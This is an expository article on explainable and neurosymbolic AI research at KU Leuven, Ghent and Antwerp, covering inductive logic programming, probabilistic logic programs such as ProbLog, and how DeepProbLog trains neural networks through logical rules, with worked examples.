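# Explainable and neurosymbolic AI research at KU Leuven, Ghent and Antwerp

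## The research groups, the question and the basic concepts

Explainable artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of methods that let people see why an AI system gave a particular output. Neurosymbolic AI is the study of systems that combine neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit logic, which people can write as rules. The two fields overlap because a written rule seems easier for a person to check than the very long list of numbers that makes up a neural network. Researchers work on both at KU Leuven, Ghent University and the University of Antwerp, all in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium.

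Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025) write in *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* that neurosymbolic AI should make models that contain neural networks easier to interpret and more robust, and reduce the amount of data they need. The open question is whether such models are easier to interpret, and also easier to verify, than purely neural ones, which turn input into output using only learned numerical weights.

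"Neurosymbolic" is a broad term. In *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, De Smet and De Raedt (2025) complain of an "alphabet soup" of systems and cite Henry Kautz's classification of six ways to combine neural and symbolic methods. They use the term in a narrow sense, which the Leuven work mostly shares, for systems in which a neural network reads the raw input and explicit logic computes or constrains the output.

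### Who works where

At KU Leuven the neurosymbolic work comes mainly from the section for Declarative Languages and Artificial Intelligence (DTAI) in the Department of Computer Science. Researchportal.be, a public register of Flemish research, lists 152 current researchers there. The DeepLog paper's senior authors are Giuseppe Marra and Luc De Raedt, who also directs the university's AI institute, Leuven.AI. The institute's *Members* list places Marra, Wannes Meert, Tias Guns and Bart Bogaerts in DTAI and has Jesse Davis as a co-lead for machine learning and data science. Davis works on learning from structured data, much of it from sport. Meert has written on verifying tree ensembles, classifiers that add up or average the outputs of many decision trees.

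Guns and Bogaerts study constraint solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a list of conditions, such as a timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, Guns plans a solver that can answer its user's questions with explanations and alternatives. Bogaerts wants solvers to produce proofs that let people check the answers.

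In the same department, Katrien Verbert and Vero Vanden Abeele lead the *Augment* group of imec, a Leuven research centre for chips and digital technology. The group belongs to the human-computer interaction section and studies the people who receive explanations.

Ghent's work is more spread out. Thomas Demeester is an associate professor at IDLab, a laboratory shared by Ghent University and imec, where he and Chris Develder lead the Text-to-Knowledge cluster on language processing. Demeester's *Short bio & research interests* mentions neurosymbolic work on clinical reasoning but says he now spends most of his time on AI for drug design. Tijl De Bie leads the Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics (AIDA) Research Group, also within IDLab. Yvan Saeys works at Ghent University and at VIB, the Flemish life-sciences institute. The *Saeys Lab* entry on researchportal.be says he studies the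 robustness and interpretability of machine learning, with biomedical uses.

At Antwerp, David Martens heads the business faculty's Applied Data Mining Research Group. The group works on explainable and responsible AI. Walter Daelemans is full professor of computational linguistics at the CLiPS research centre. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a current project on making legal question answering less prone to fabrication and easier to explain.

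### An alarm, two networks and two rules

Derkinderen and colleagues use a small example that contains all the basic parts. A building has a camera and a seismic sensor, and an alarm must go off when there is a burglary or an earthquake.

A neural network processes the camera's video. The network is a function that takes the video's pixel values as input and has a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the output to the next layer. The final output is a number between 0 and 1, which is used as the probability that the video shows a burglary. To train the network, a programmer runs it on examples, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and uses an algorithm to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Reading the trained weights would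 reveal almost nothing about what the network classifies as a burglary. Another network estimates the probability of an earthquake from seismic readings in the same way.

The rule for the alarm needs no training, because people already know it. In a logic program, which is a list of if-then rules from which a computer derives conclusions, it takes two lines:

```
alarm(Video, Seismic) :- burglary(Video).
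alarm(Video, Seismic) :- earthquake(Seismic).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and Video and Seismic stand for any input recordings. Logic programs also follow the closed-world assumption, which treats anything the rules cannot derive as false. So if there is no burglary and no earthquake, the alarm does not sound, although neither line mentions that case. In ordinary first-order logic, the same two statements would not determine whether the alarm sounds in that case.

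The networks deliver probabilities, though, where the rules expect true or false. Suppose the camera network gives burglary a probability of 0.8 and the seismic network gives earthquake 0.1. There are four possible worlds, one for each way of making the two facts true or false. If the facts are independent, the probability of each world is a product:

| Burglary | Earthquake | Probability of this world | Alarm |
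|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | rings |
| true | false | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | rings |
| false | true | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | rings |
| false | false | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | silent |

Adding up the probabilities of the worlds in which the alarm rings gives 0.82. This calculation is called weighted model counting. The number of worlds grows quickly, since *n* uncertain facts make 2ⁿ worlds, so Derkinderen and colleagues rewrite the formula as cases that don't overlap, here a burglary, or an earthquake without a burglary. If *b* and *e* are the two network outputs, the sum becomes *b* + (1 − *b*) × *e*, which is again 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. A graph of such additions and multiplications is called an arithmetic circuit. A computer can differentiate it, so the training signal can pass back through the rule to both networks. Despite the independence assumption, a modeller can still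 express a dependence by adding facts and rules.

De Smet and De Raedt turn this recipe into a general definition:

F(φ) = ∫ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω) dm(ω)

In this formula, φ is the statement ("burglary or earthquake") and ω is a possible world. In the simplest case, the logic function l is 1 if φ is true in that world and 0 if it is not. The belief function b is the weight that the networks give to the world, such as the 0.72 in the table. The integral adds everything up, and with finitely many worlds it is the sum above. They fit 26 published systems into this formula, including DeepProbLog, the best-known Leuven system.

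Some of those systems replace probability with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. The outputs look alike but mean different things. If both networks output 0.5, the probability of "burglary or earthquake" is 0.75. Łukasiewicz fuzzy logic instead adds the two values and caps the result at 1, which makes the statement completely true. Derkinderen and colleagues consider the fuzzy numbers harder to interpret, especially after several steps of inference, so readers need to know which kind a neurosymbolic model uses to interpret it.

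### Rules in the architecture and rules in the loss

In the alarm model so far, the rule is part of the architecture. The model has no separate network for the alarm. It uses the rule to compute the alarm probability from the outputs of the two networks, so it cannot break the rule, however badly those networks are trained.

The other approach uses the logic only during training. A programmer trains three networks, for burglary, earthquake and alarm, and adds to the loss a penalty for violating the constraint that the alarm rings exactly when there is a burglary or an earthquake. One common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the constraint holds. If the networks again output 0.8 for burglary and 0.1 for earthquake, and the alarm network outputs 0.3, the constraint holds with probability 0.82 × 0.3 + 0.18 × 0.7, or about 0.37, and the penalty is about 0.99. If the alarm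 output is 0.9, the probability is about 0.76 and the penalty about 0.28. Training therefore pushes the alarm output up. But the finished model does not enforce the constraint, so the alarm network may still output 0.3 on a later night when the burglary network outputs 0.8.

Derkinderen and colleagues ran both approaches in the same software, which makes the comparison cleaner than one between different systems. In one task, the model was given a 4×4 sudoku made of handwritten digits and had to predict whether the grid was valid. The score was average precision, which is higher when a model ranks valid grids above invalid ones. The median was 99.7% with probabilistic logic in the architecture and 52.7% with the same logic in the loss, which was no better than a purely neural baseline. Another task was to add two numbers written as images of digits. All three models got between 97% and 98%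 right with one digit per number. With four digits, the model with the rule in its architecture got 91.8% right, the one with the rule in its loss got 0.04%, and the baseline got none.

The gap arises because a rule in the architecture does the arithmetic, so the network only has to recognise digits, which does not get harder as the numbers get longer. When the rule is only a penalty in the loss, the network has to learn the whole task. Building the logic into the architecture takes more computing time, however. With a more compact encoding of the same addition task, the model with built-in logic took about 5 milliseconds per batch for single digits, compared with 0.4 milliseconds for the network without logic. A model with logic in the loss runs as fast as the network without logic.

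These tasks favour the architecture about as strongly as a task can, because the rule fully determines the answer once the digits are right. Derkinderen and colleagues present the numbers as a demonstration of their software and did not tune the penalty's weight. Building logic into the architecture is also not enough by itself. Łukasiewicz logic, used this way, scored 50.0% on the sudokus. Its derivative is zero over whole ranges of input, which leaves the network with no signal to learn from.

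### Reading, faithfulness and proof

"Easier to interpret or verify" bundles together three questions, and the alarm shows how their answers can come apart.

**Can a person read the model?** This is interpretability in the everyday sense. Anyone can read the two alarm rules in a few seconds, but the rules don't show how burglary(Video) gets its value, because that comes from a neural network. A statement of this kind is called a neural predicate. In its entry on a project under Marra and De Raedt, CORDIS gives the example of monitoring hospital patients for sepsis, where the system turns raw medical data into probabilistic observations and a logic program reasons from those, "making predictions transparent and explainable". That seems right for the steps after the observations, but a doctor who doubts one of the observations still has to question a network that can't be read like the rules.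 Readability also depends on the reader. KU Leuven's *PhD position in Human-centred Explainable Constraint Solving*, a vacancy from June 2026, acknowledges that explanations of constraint solvers often do not suit their intended users, despite much work on the algorithms.

An explanation is **faithful** to the degree that it describes what the model actually computes. Suppose the camera shakes in every earthquake, and the burglary network has learned to respond to shaking as well as to burglars. The alarm still rings when it should and the model still obeys its rules, but it gives "burglary" as the reason for an alarm that an earthquake caused. The rule describes the calculation correctly, but the concept's name is misleading. Something similar can happen in the sudoku task. A valid grid stays valid if all its 2s and 3s are swapped, so Derkinderen and colleagues point out that the classifier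 can learn any matching of symbols to images. A precision of 99.7% therefore doesn't show that the model uses "3" for images of a three.

**Can someone prove a property for all inputs?** Formal verification either proves that a property holds for every input in a stated set or finds an input that breaks it. For the alarm with built-in rules, a one-line proof shows that the alarm probability is never lower than the burglary probability, because *b* + (1 − *b*) × *e* is at least *b* whenever *b* and *e* lie between 0 and 1. This holds for every video, every seismic reading and every setting of the weights. Proving the same property for the version with a penalty would require analysing the trained alarm network itself. The building's owner probably cares about whether the alarm rings whenever a burglar is in view, but that is a claim about pixels, and the rule does not help prove it in either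 version.

A model can be verified even if it is hard to read. DTAI's *Versatile Verification of Soccer Analytics Models* describes work on tree ensembles that assign a value to each action in a football match. The verification revealed nearly identical sequences of play that the models valued quite differently. Such inputs, changed slightly so that the model's output changes, are called adversarial examples.

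Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models are readable by design. A short list of rules or a small decision tree is its own explanation, because the text a person reads is the calculation the computer performs. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a trained model without changing it. It might be a counterfactual explanation (had the figure at the window not been there, the alarm would have stayed silent) or a feature attribution, which scores each part of the image for its contribution. Post-hoc methods are attractive because they work on models that nobody could read directly, but their explanations are separate from the model, so their faithfulness has to be tested. Martens has argued for trying readable models before giving up on them. INSEAD Knowledge's *David Martens* page lists an article with F. Candelon and T. Evgeniou that advises companies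 to think twice before rejecting simpler, more explainable algorithms. A neurosymbolic model falls between the two kinds, because its rules are readable by design but its networks may need post-hoc explanation.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A mathematical proof always holds for the model it defines, but it cannot show that a network trained on real data has learned the right concepts. Benchmark experiments measure accuracy and computing time on fixed sets of examples, but as the sudokus show, a model can score high even when its concepts are scrambled. In simulated environments, researchers can count how often an agent breaks a safety rule, but only in worlds simple enough to program. Formal verification determines whether a trained model has one stated property for one stated set of inputs, and people still have to choose a property worth proving.

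Tests of explanation algorithms give the most direct evidence about faithfulness, because they can compare an explanation with what the model does when its input changes. Only studies with people can establish whether anyone understands an explanation or makes better decisions with it, and the results depend on who took part and what they had to do. Documents from funders and safety programmes record what researchers set out to achieve and what they hoped logic would contribute, but these aims and hopes are not evidence that a method works.

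## Learning logical rules and probabilities from data: KU Leuven since the 1990s

In the 1990s, researchers at KU Leuven wanted a computer to find rules from facts in which every word already had a definite meaning. This was nearly the opposite of the problem in the alarm model, where people wrote the rules and the networks learned the rest.

This field is inductive logic programming (ILP), which Cropper and Dumančić (2022), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, define as machine learning that looks for a set of logical rules generalising the training examples. Muggleton and De Raedt (1994), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, surveyed its theory and methods while it was still new. An ILP system gets background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺, negative examples E⁻ and a language that limits which rules it may consider. It must find a hypothesis H, a set of rules, that meets two conditions:

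- B ∧ H ⊨ E⁺: the background and the rules together imply every positive example.
- B ∧ H ∧ E⁻ ⊭ □: the background, the rules and the negative examples do not contradict each other (□ stands for a contradiction).

B alone must not imply all the positives, or there would be nothing to learn.

Take a family in which Henry is a parent of Jane, and Jane is a parent of John and Alice. The positive examples are that Henry is a grandparent of John and of Alice. The negatives are that John is a grandparent of Henry and that Henry is a grandparent of Jane. A system can start with the most general rule and add conditions:

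| Candidate rule | Positives covered | Negatives covered |
|---|---|---|
| grandparent(X,Y). | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Y). | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z). | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y). | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The last rule is correct. The second covers no positive examples, and since adding conditions can only make a rule cover less, the system can drop it and every longer version of it. Without this kind of pruning, the search would be infeasible on a real database. Most systems use θ-subsumption to identify which rules are longer versions of others. Under θ-subsumption, rule C₁ is at least as general as rule C₂ if some substitution θ for the variables of C₁ turns it into a part of C₂. Muggleton and De Raedt report that, with enough background knowledge, two systems of the time could learn a complete sorting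 program from as few as six or ten examples.

### Claudien, TILDE and the blocks world

In standard ILP, one example can depend on another. Whether *d* is in the list [e, d, c, b] depends on whether *d* is in [d, c, b], so the system may need the whole dataset to check a single example. *Scaling Up Inductive Logic Programming by Learning From Interpretations* (Blockeel, De Raedt and colleagues, 2000) describes the Leuven solution, which makes each example a small database of its own, called an interpretation. A water molecule, for instance, is a list of three atoms and two bonds, and the computer can test a rule on it without looking at any other molecule. With this approach, the system can no longer learn recursive definitions such as the one for list membership, but De Raedt and Sašo Džeroski proved in 1994 that the learning problem is tractable. If the maximum length of the rules and the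 number of arguments in each statement are fixed, the number of examples and the computing time needed grow only polynomially.

Claudien, a Leuven system from the same period, works without a target concept or negative examples. It searches from general to specific for all the rules that hold in a database. Muggleton and De Raedt illustrate this with four facts: Luc is male, Lieve is female, and both are human. The resulting rules are that males are human, females are human, every human is male or female, and nobody is both. This search is more conservative than standard ILP. If Tweety and Oliver are birds and the database records only that Tweety flies, a standard system may induce the rule that all birds fly. Claudien would reject that rule, because under the closed-world assumption Oliver does not fly.

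Hendrik Blockeel and De Raedt's TILDE (1998) learns decision trees. Blockeel and colleagues demonstrate it on Bongard problems, puzzles in which the solver has to work out what distinguishes two sets of pictures. At the top of the tree TILDE tries every test that the user's settings allow, such as whether the picture has a triangle, a square or a circle. It keeps the test that best separates the two classes, sends the pictures that pass to the left and the others to the right, and repeats the process in each branch. Below the triangle test, a further test can refer to the same triangle and check whether it lies inside something. An ordinary decision tree cannot do this, because each of its tests compares one fixed attribute with a value. The finished tree translates into three lines:

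```
class(pos) :- triangle(X), inside(X,Y), !.
class(neg) :- triangle(X), !.
class(neg).
```

The exclamation mark makes the computer stop at the first rule that applies, so a picture is positive if it has a triangle inside another object and negative otherwise.

In experiments with up to about 100,000 examples, TILDE's running time grew linearly with the number of examples. But the user has to specify which tests the tree may contain, and a greedy search can miss a test that is useful only in combination with the next one. To address this, TILDE lets the user name pairs of tests to try together.

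Van Laer and De Raedt (2000) turned this experience into a method in *How to Upgrade Propositional Learners to First Order Logic*. The method starts with a proven learner for tabular data, replaces each table row with an interpretation and each attribute test with a logical statement, orders the rules by θ-subsumption, and leaves the rest of the learner unchanged. TILDE came from the decision-tree program C4.5 in this way, and the rule learner ICL came from CN2.

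In *Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Džeroski and colleagues (2001) applied the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. They tested it in the blocks world, where an agent stacks blocks without knowing beforehand what its actions do. An agent that learns the value of "put block *a* on block *b*" has to start again when the goal involves blocks *c* and *d*. With variables in place of the names, it can reuse what it learned, and they report that it could also do so in more complex situations. However, the blocks world is very small, and the agent receives its facts already in logical form.

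### Rules about molecules

The best-known test of ILP on scientific data came from Oxford and the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London. In *Theories for mutagenicity*, Srinivasan, Muggleton and colleagues (1996) tried to predict which of 230 nitroaromatic compounds cause a high rate of mutations. These compounds occur in car exhaust and the manufacture of many chemicals, and some cause cancer. Modelling software turned the molecules into 12,203 facts about atoms and bonds.

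Muggleton's ILP system Progol received these facts and two measurements of each whole molecule. The competing methods received the same two measurements and two structural features that chemists had designed for this very dataset. An earlier chemical study had already set aside 42 compounds that did not suit regression, so Srinivasan and colleagues report them separately:

| Method | Accuracy on 188 compounds | Accuracy on 42 compounds |
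|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 89% | 67% |
| Neural network | 89% | 69% |
| Decision tree | 88% | 83% |
| Progol, atoms and bonds only | 82% | 83% |
| Progol, with definitions of rings and chemical groups | 88% | 83% |
| Always guessing the larger class | 66% | 69% |

They had conjectured that ILP would do significantly better than the simpler methods, but concluded that it did about as well. Progol's lead over regression on the 42 compounds came from seven that Progol classified correctly and regression did not. An ordinary decision tree matched Progol.

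Progol's rules are more impressive than its accuracy. Its theory for the 42 compounds was a single rule, which describes a double bond attached to a five-membered aromatic ring. Srinivasan and colleagues call this a new structural alert, a pattern that indicates a likely mutagen, and they offer a chemical reason why it should matter. Another rule covered five compounds that were much less active than expected. The earlier study had given these compounds their own variable because nobody could explain their low activity. The rule places them in a wider class of molecules that have a five-membered ring and a certain electronic energy of at most −1.145.

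So experts could use these rules, at least in that a chemist can compare them with theory and look for the pattern in a new compound. Muggleton and De Raedt had already argued that people easily understand ILP rules, unlike neural networks, and had pointed to results on drugs and proteins published in the journals of those fields. Publication shows that some specialists found the rules valuable, but not how well chemists in general understood them.

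Van Laer and De Raedt compared four ILP systems on the 188 compounds. Using only atoms and bonds, ICL reached 80.9% accuracy, Progol 76%, TILDE 75% and FOIL, an older rule learner, 61%, which is worse than always guessing the larger class. Adding charges, whole-molecule measurements and definitions of ring structures raised accuracy to 88.3%, 88%, 86% and 82%, respectively. ICL's accuracy varied by about eight points between test rounds, so the order of the top three means little. The extra background knowledge affected accuracy more than the choice among those three systems.

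*An Extended Transformation Approach to Inductive Logic Programming* further argues that, with enough effort put into constructing features, simple rule learners for ordinary tables can also solve complex relational tasks. If that is right, much of the accuracy and readability is due to the people who chose the vocabulary.

### Adding probabilities

Taken literally, the definition of ILP does not allow for errors in the data. If two molecules have identical descriptions but a laboratory labels one active and the other inactive, no set of rules can cover the first without covering the second. Practical systems therefore relaxed the definition. Srinivasan and colleagues let each Progol rule cover up to five negatives, and TILDE gives each leaf of its tree the majority class of the examples that reach it. This lets a system learn from noisy data, but a plain rule still gives a yes-or-no answer,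 however uncertain the facts behind it. Muggleton and De Raedt attached probabilities to whole hypotheses, which helps in choosing between two theories but cannot express doubt about a single fact.

Statistical relational AI puts the probabilities into the program itself. Marra, Dumančić and colleagues (2021), in *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two families. One is probabilistic logic programs, in which each uncertain fact has a probability and the rules stay strict. In their version of the alarm example, a burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.05. The alarm rings if either occurs, which has probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145. A neighbour, Mary, hears the alarm with probability 0.3 and calls if she does, so she calls with probability 0.145 × 0.3, or about 0.04.

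Counting is enough to estimate the probability of a burglary if every burglary was recorded. If only Mary's calls were recorded, an algorithm has to adjust the hidden probabilities until the program's predictions fit the data. Taisuke Sato published the first learning algorithm for programs of this kind.

The other family, whose main example is Markov logic, attaches weights to the rules. In one example from Marra and colleagues, the rule that people who smoke get those they influence to smoke has a weight of 2.0. A world that breaks this rule once is e², or about 7.4, times less likely than one that obeys it and is otherwise equal in weight. Rules of this kind tolerate exceptions, but their weights are harder to interpret than probabilities. A probability of 0.1 for a burglary can be read directly, whereas the effect of a weight of 2.0 on any one person's chance of smoking depends on all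 the other rules.

ProbLog, the probabilistic language on which DeepProbLog builds, belongs to the first family. De Raedt, Angelika Kimmig and Hannu Toivonen introduced it in 2007 and tried it on the discovery of links in biological databases. These databases connect genes, proteins and diseases, and the evidence for some connections is much stronger than for others. A biologist may want to know how likely it is that some chain of links joins a gene to a disease. Two rules define a chain:

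```
path(X,Y) :- link(X,Y).
path(X,Y) :- link(X,Z), path(Z,Y).
```

Suppose a gene is linked to a protein with probability 0.9, and the protein is linked to a disease with probability 0.7. If the links are independent, the chain exists with probability 0.63. Real databases contain many chains that share links, so ProbLog has to avoid counting the same possible world twice. The user can look at the chains behind an answer and check each link against its source.

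### What neurosymbolic AI took over

Marra and colleagues argue that neurosymbolic AI has essentially the same goal as the older field of statistical relational AI, and that the two share the same problems and techniques. The two communities had little contact. Researchers in statistical relational AI kept the meaning of the logic clear and mostly learned simple numerical parameters, while neurosymbolic researchers wanted models that scale and often paid less attention to what the logic meant.

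The parallel is closest in how the systems use rules. A probabilistic logic program derives conclusions from uncertain facts, and replacing its fixed probability of 0.1 for a burglary with the output of a camera network gives the alarm model with built-in rules. Markov logic treats rules as constraints that make a world less probable when it breaks them, which resembles a penalty in the loss.

Neurosymbolic AI has only partly adopted rule learning. Marra and colleagues compare 22 neurosymbolic systems, and fewer than half of them learn any rules. The others use rules supplied by people and learn only the numerical parameters, so their readable rules are less informative. Chemists learned something new from Progol's structural alert, whereas the building's owner learns from the alarm rule only what somebody already wrote down.

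The early systems also had inputs that people could check, an advantage that a model starting from images or text lacks. TILDE received each Bongard picture as a list of statements such as triangle(o2) and inside(o2, o1), which anyone could compare with the picture. If a neural network supplies the statements, their names may mislead, as "burglary" did when its network responded to shaking. A similar problem already existed with the molecules. The energy in Progol's rule about the five puzzling compounds comes from a quantum-mechanical model, and the rule does not explain it, so a chemist who doubts the figure has to examine that model. The problem was milder there because chemists wrote the model's equations and can look them up.

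## How DeepProbLog joins a neural network to a logic program

ProbLog attaches a fixed probability to each uncertain fact. DeepProbLog lets a neural network compute that probability from an image or other raw input, and leaves the rest of ProbLog unchanged. Researchers from KU Leuven, Cardiff and Ghent introduced the language in a short paper, *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018), and described it fully in a longer one (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019).

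### What a ProbLog program means

The longer paper's alarm program also includes two people, Mary and John, who may hear the alarm and call. With some names shortened, it looks like this:

```
0.1::burglary.
0.2::earthquake.
0.5::hears(mary).
0.4::hears(john).

alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- earthquake.
calls(X) :- alarm, hears(X).
```

The number before "::" is the probability that the fact is true, and the comma in the last rule means "and". Each of the four facts can be true or false, so there are 16 possible worlds. The facts are independent, so the probability of a world is the product of the probabilities that each fact is true or false as it is in that world. For example, the world with a burglary, no earthquake, and an alarm that Mary hears and John does not has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.024.

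The rules determine everything else in that world, so the alarm rings, Mary calls and John doesn't. Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues point out in *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* (2013) that a world with a burglary and a silent alarm has probability zero. The probability of a query, such as calls(mary), is the sum of the probabilities of all worlds in which it is true. Most probabilistic logic programming languages use this definition, which Taisuke Sato published in 1995.

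Conclusions can depend on each other even when the facts are independent. Mary calls with probability 0.14 and John with probability 0.112. If their calls were independent, the probability that both call would be about 0.016, but the program gives 0.056 because both calls depend on the same alarm. If John has called, the alarm must have rung, so the probability that Mary calls rises to 0.5.

Rules may also refer to themselves. In one of Fierens and colleagues' examples, people smoke if a smoker influences them. Suppose Ann and Bob influence each other and nothing else makes either smoke. Under the closed-world assumption, neither smokes, whereas the same rules in first-order logic would also allow both to smoke. Sato's own language, PRISM, does not accept such circular rules.

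### From program to circuit

ProbLog answers a query in four steps. First, it grounds the program, which means replacing variables with the people or objects relevant to the query. It reasons backwards from calls(mary), replacing X with mary and dropping the fact about John's hearing, which leaves three facts and eight worlds.

Second, it turns the grounded rules into a formula that defines the query:

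calls(mary) ↔ hears(mary) ∧ (burglary ∨ earthquake)

The sign ↔ means "exactly when", ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Three of the eight worlds make the query true:

| Burglary | Earthquake | Mary hears the alarm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | true | 0.09 |
| true | false | true | 0.04 |
| true | true | true | 0.01 |

They add up to 0.14. Listing every world is easy with three facts, but with thirty there would be about a billion worlds, so ProbLog does not list them.

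The third step, knowledge compilation, rewrites the formula so that a computer can calculate with it directly. The compiler splits every "or" into cases that don't overlap, as in the first alarm example. Without this split, replacing "or" with addition would give 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.15, which is too high because it counts the world with both a burglary and an earthquake twice. The compiler also ensures that the two sides of every "and" share no facts, so their probabilities can be multiplied.

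Several logical forms meet these conditions. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares such forms by compactness and by which questions a computer can answer on them in polynomial time. DeepProbLog uses sentential decision diagrams, which Manhaeve and colleagues describe as the most compact suitable form available at the time.

In the fourth step, ProbLog turns the compiled formula into an arithmetic circuit by replacing each "or" with addition, each "and" with multiplication and each fact with its probability. The circuit computes 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.14. The first and third steps can take a lot of computation, and the circuit can grow very large. But a finished circuit is quick to evaluate, and ProbLog can reuse it when the probabilities change.

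*Semirings for Probabilistic and Neuro-Symbolic Logic Programming* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same method can find the most probable explanation by taking the maximum over the worlds instead of their sum. For Mary's call, that explanation is the first row of the table, an earthquake and no burglary. The program can therefore give a reason for its answer without a separate explanation method, although the reason is only as good as the facts and rules behind it.

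### Adding handwritten digits

The standard example for DeepProbLog is to add two handwritten digits from MNIST, a widely used collection of digit images. The program has two lines:

```
nn(digit_net,[Image],Digit,[0,...,9]) :: digit(Image,Digit).
addition(A,B,Sum) :- digit(A,D1), digit(B,D2), Sum is D1+D2.
```

The first line declares the neural predicate. Its neural network, digit_net, takes an image and outputs ten probabilities that add up to 1. DeepProbLog uses them as the probabilities of digit(Image,0), digit(Image,1) and so on. For a yes-or-no concept such as a burglary, the network needs only one output. The second line is the rule for addition, which contains nothing learned.

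Inference takes one extra step. After grounding, DeepProbLog runs the network on each image and writes the outputs into the program as ordinary probabilities. Take an image of a 0 and an image of a 1, and the query whether their sum is 1. Substituting every possible digit and sum into the rule would produce 10 × 10 × 19 = 1,900 versions of it. Reasoning backwards from the query produces two, because only 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 make 1. Suppose the network's outputs are these:

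| | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Second image | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The remaining probability, 0.1 for the first image and 0.2 for the second, belongs to the digits 2 to 9, which cannot be part of a sum of 1. The query has probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50.

### Training on sums alone

Each training example consists of two images and their sum, without labels for the individual digits. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the program assigns to the correct sum. For the query above, the loss is −ln 0.50, or about 0.69. To reduce the loss, the training algorithm must calculate how each network output affects the probability of the correct sum.

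In the alarm program, for example, the derivative of the probability that Mary calls is 0.45 with respect to the probability of an earthquake and 0.40 with respect to that of a burglary. *The Gradient of Algebraic Model Counting* (Maene and De Raedt, 2025) gives a formula for these derivatives. Each one is the probability of the query if the fact is true, minus its probability if the fact is false. If there is an earthquake, the alarm rings and Mary calls with probability 0.5. If there is none, only a burglary can set off the alarm, and she calls with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The difference is 0.45. For a burglary, it is 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40.

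DeepProbLog gets these derivatives from the circuit it already has. It replaces each number with a pair, made up of a probability *p* and its derivative *p*′, and changes the arithmetic accordingly:

- (*p*, *p*′) + (*q*, *q*′) = (*p* + *q*, *p*′ + *q*′)
- (*p*, *p*′) × (*q*, *q*′) = (*pq*, *p*′*q* + *pq*′)

These are the sum and product rules of school calculus. Mathematicians call a set of values with suitable addition and multiplication a semiring, and this one is the gradient semiring. Keeping a separate derivative for each learnable fact gives the following calculation:

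| Part of the circuit | Probability | Derivative for earthquake | Derivative for burglary |
|---|---|---|---|
| earthquake | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| burglary | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| no burglary | 0.9 | 0 | −1 |
| earthquake and no burglary | 0.18 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| alarm | 0.28 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Mary calls | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The chain rule then connects the circuit to the network. If θ is one of the network's weights, *L* the loss, *P* the probability of the query and *p*ᵢ the network's outputs, then

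d*L*/dθ = d*L*/d*P* × Σᵢ (d*P*/d*p*ᵢ × d*p*ᵢ/dθ)

In the digit example, d*L*/d*P* is −1/0.50, or −2. The circuit supplies d*P*/d*p*ᵢ, which is 0.6 for "the first image is a 0" and 0.2 for "the first image is a 1". The last factor comes from backpropagation, the standard algorithm for calculating how a network's weights affect its outputs. Because the same network processes both images, the algorithm adds their contributions. The logic doesn't need access to the weights, nor the network to the rules.

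The arithmetic shows how a network can learn digits from their sums. The reading "0, then 1" accounts for 0.48 of the 0.50, or 96%. With the usual output layer, the training step for the first image is therefore the same as if someone had labelled it 96% a 0 and 4% a 1. At the start of training, the network can't yet tell the digits apart, so both readings are about equally likely. But some sums allow only one reading: a total of 0 means two 0s, and a total of 18 means two 9s. Once the network recognises 0s, a total of 1 identifies the other image as a 1, and so on. In some tasks, several readings fit all the data, and training can settle on the wrong one.

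DeepProbLog can also learn the program's own probabilities. In a game from the 2018 paper, a player flips two coins, draws a ball from an urn, and wins if the ball is red or at least one coin shows heads. The training data record only wins and losses. Suppose the network gives heads a probability of 0.9 for the first coin and 0.2 for the second, and the program's current estimate for a red ball is 0.5. The probability of winning is 0.96, and its derivatives are 0.4 for the first coin, 0.05 for the second and 0.08 for the ball. Each derivative is the probability that the other two ways of winning both fail. The second coin's derivative is small because the first coin probably shows heads, which is enough to win.

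Unlike the network's weights, these learned probabilities have a meaning that a person can understand. In another program, Manhaeve and colleagues added a fact called "noisy" to allow for wrong labels. When they replaced 40% of the sums with random numbers, the program learned a probability of 0.415 for this fact.

### What the design guarantees

Like the alarm model with built-in rules, a DeepProbLog program always computes its output by applying the written rules to the concepts, whatever the network's weights. Derkinderen and colleagues call this "hard guarantees of rule satisfaction conditioned on the neural network's predictions" in their DeepLog paper. A user can also query the concepts, so if a sum is wrong, the digit probabilities show which image the network misread.

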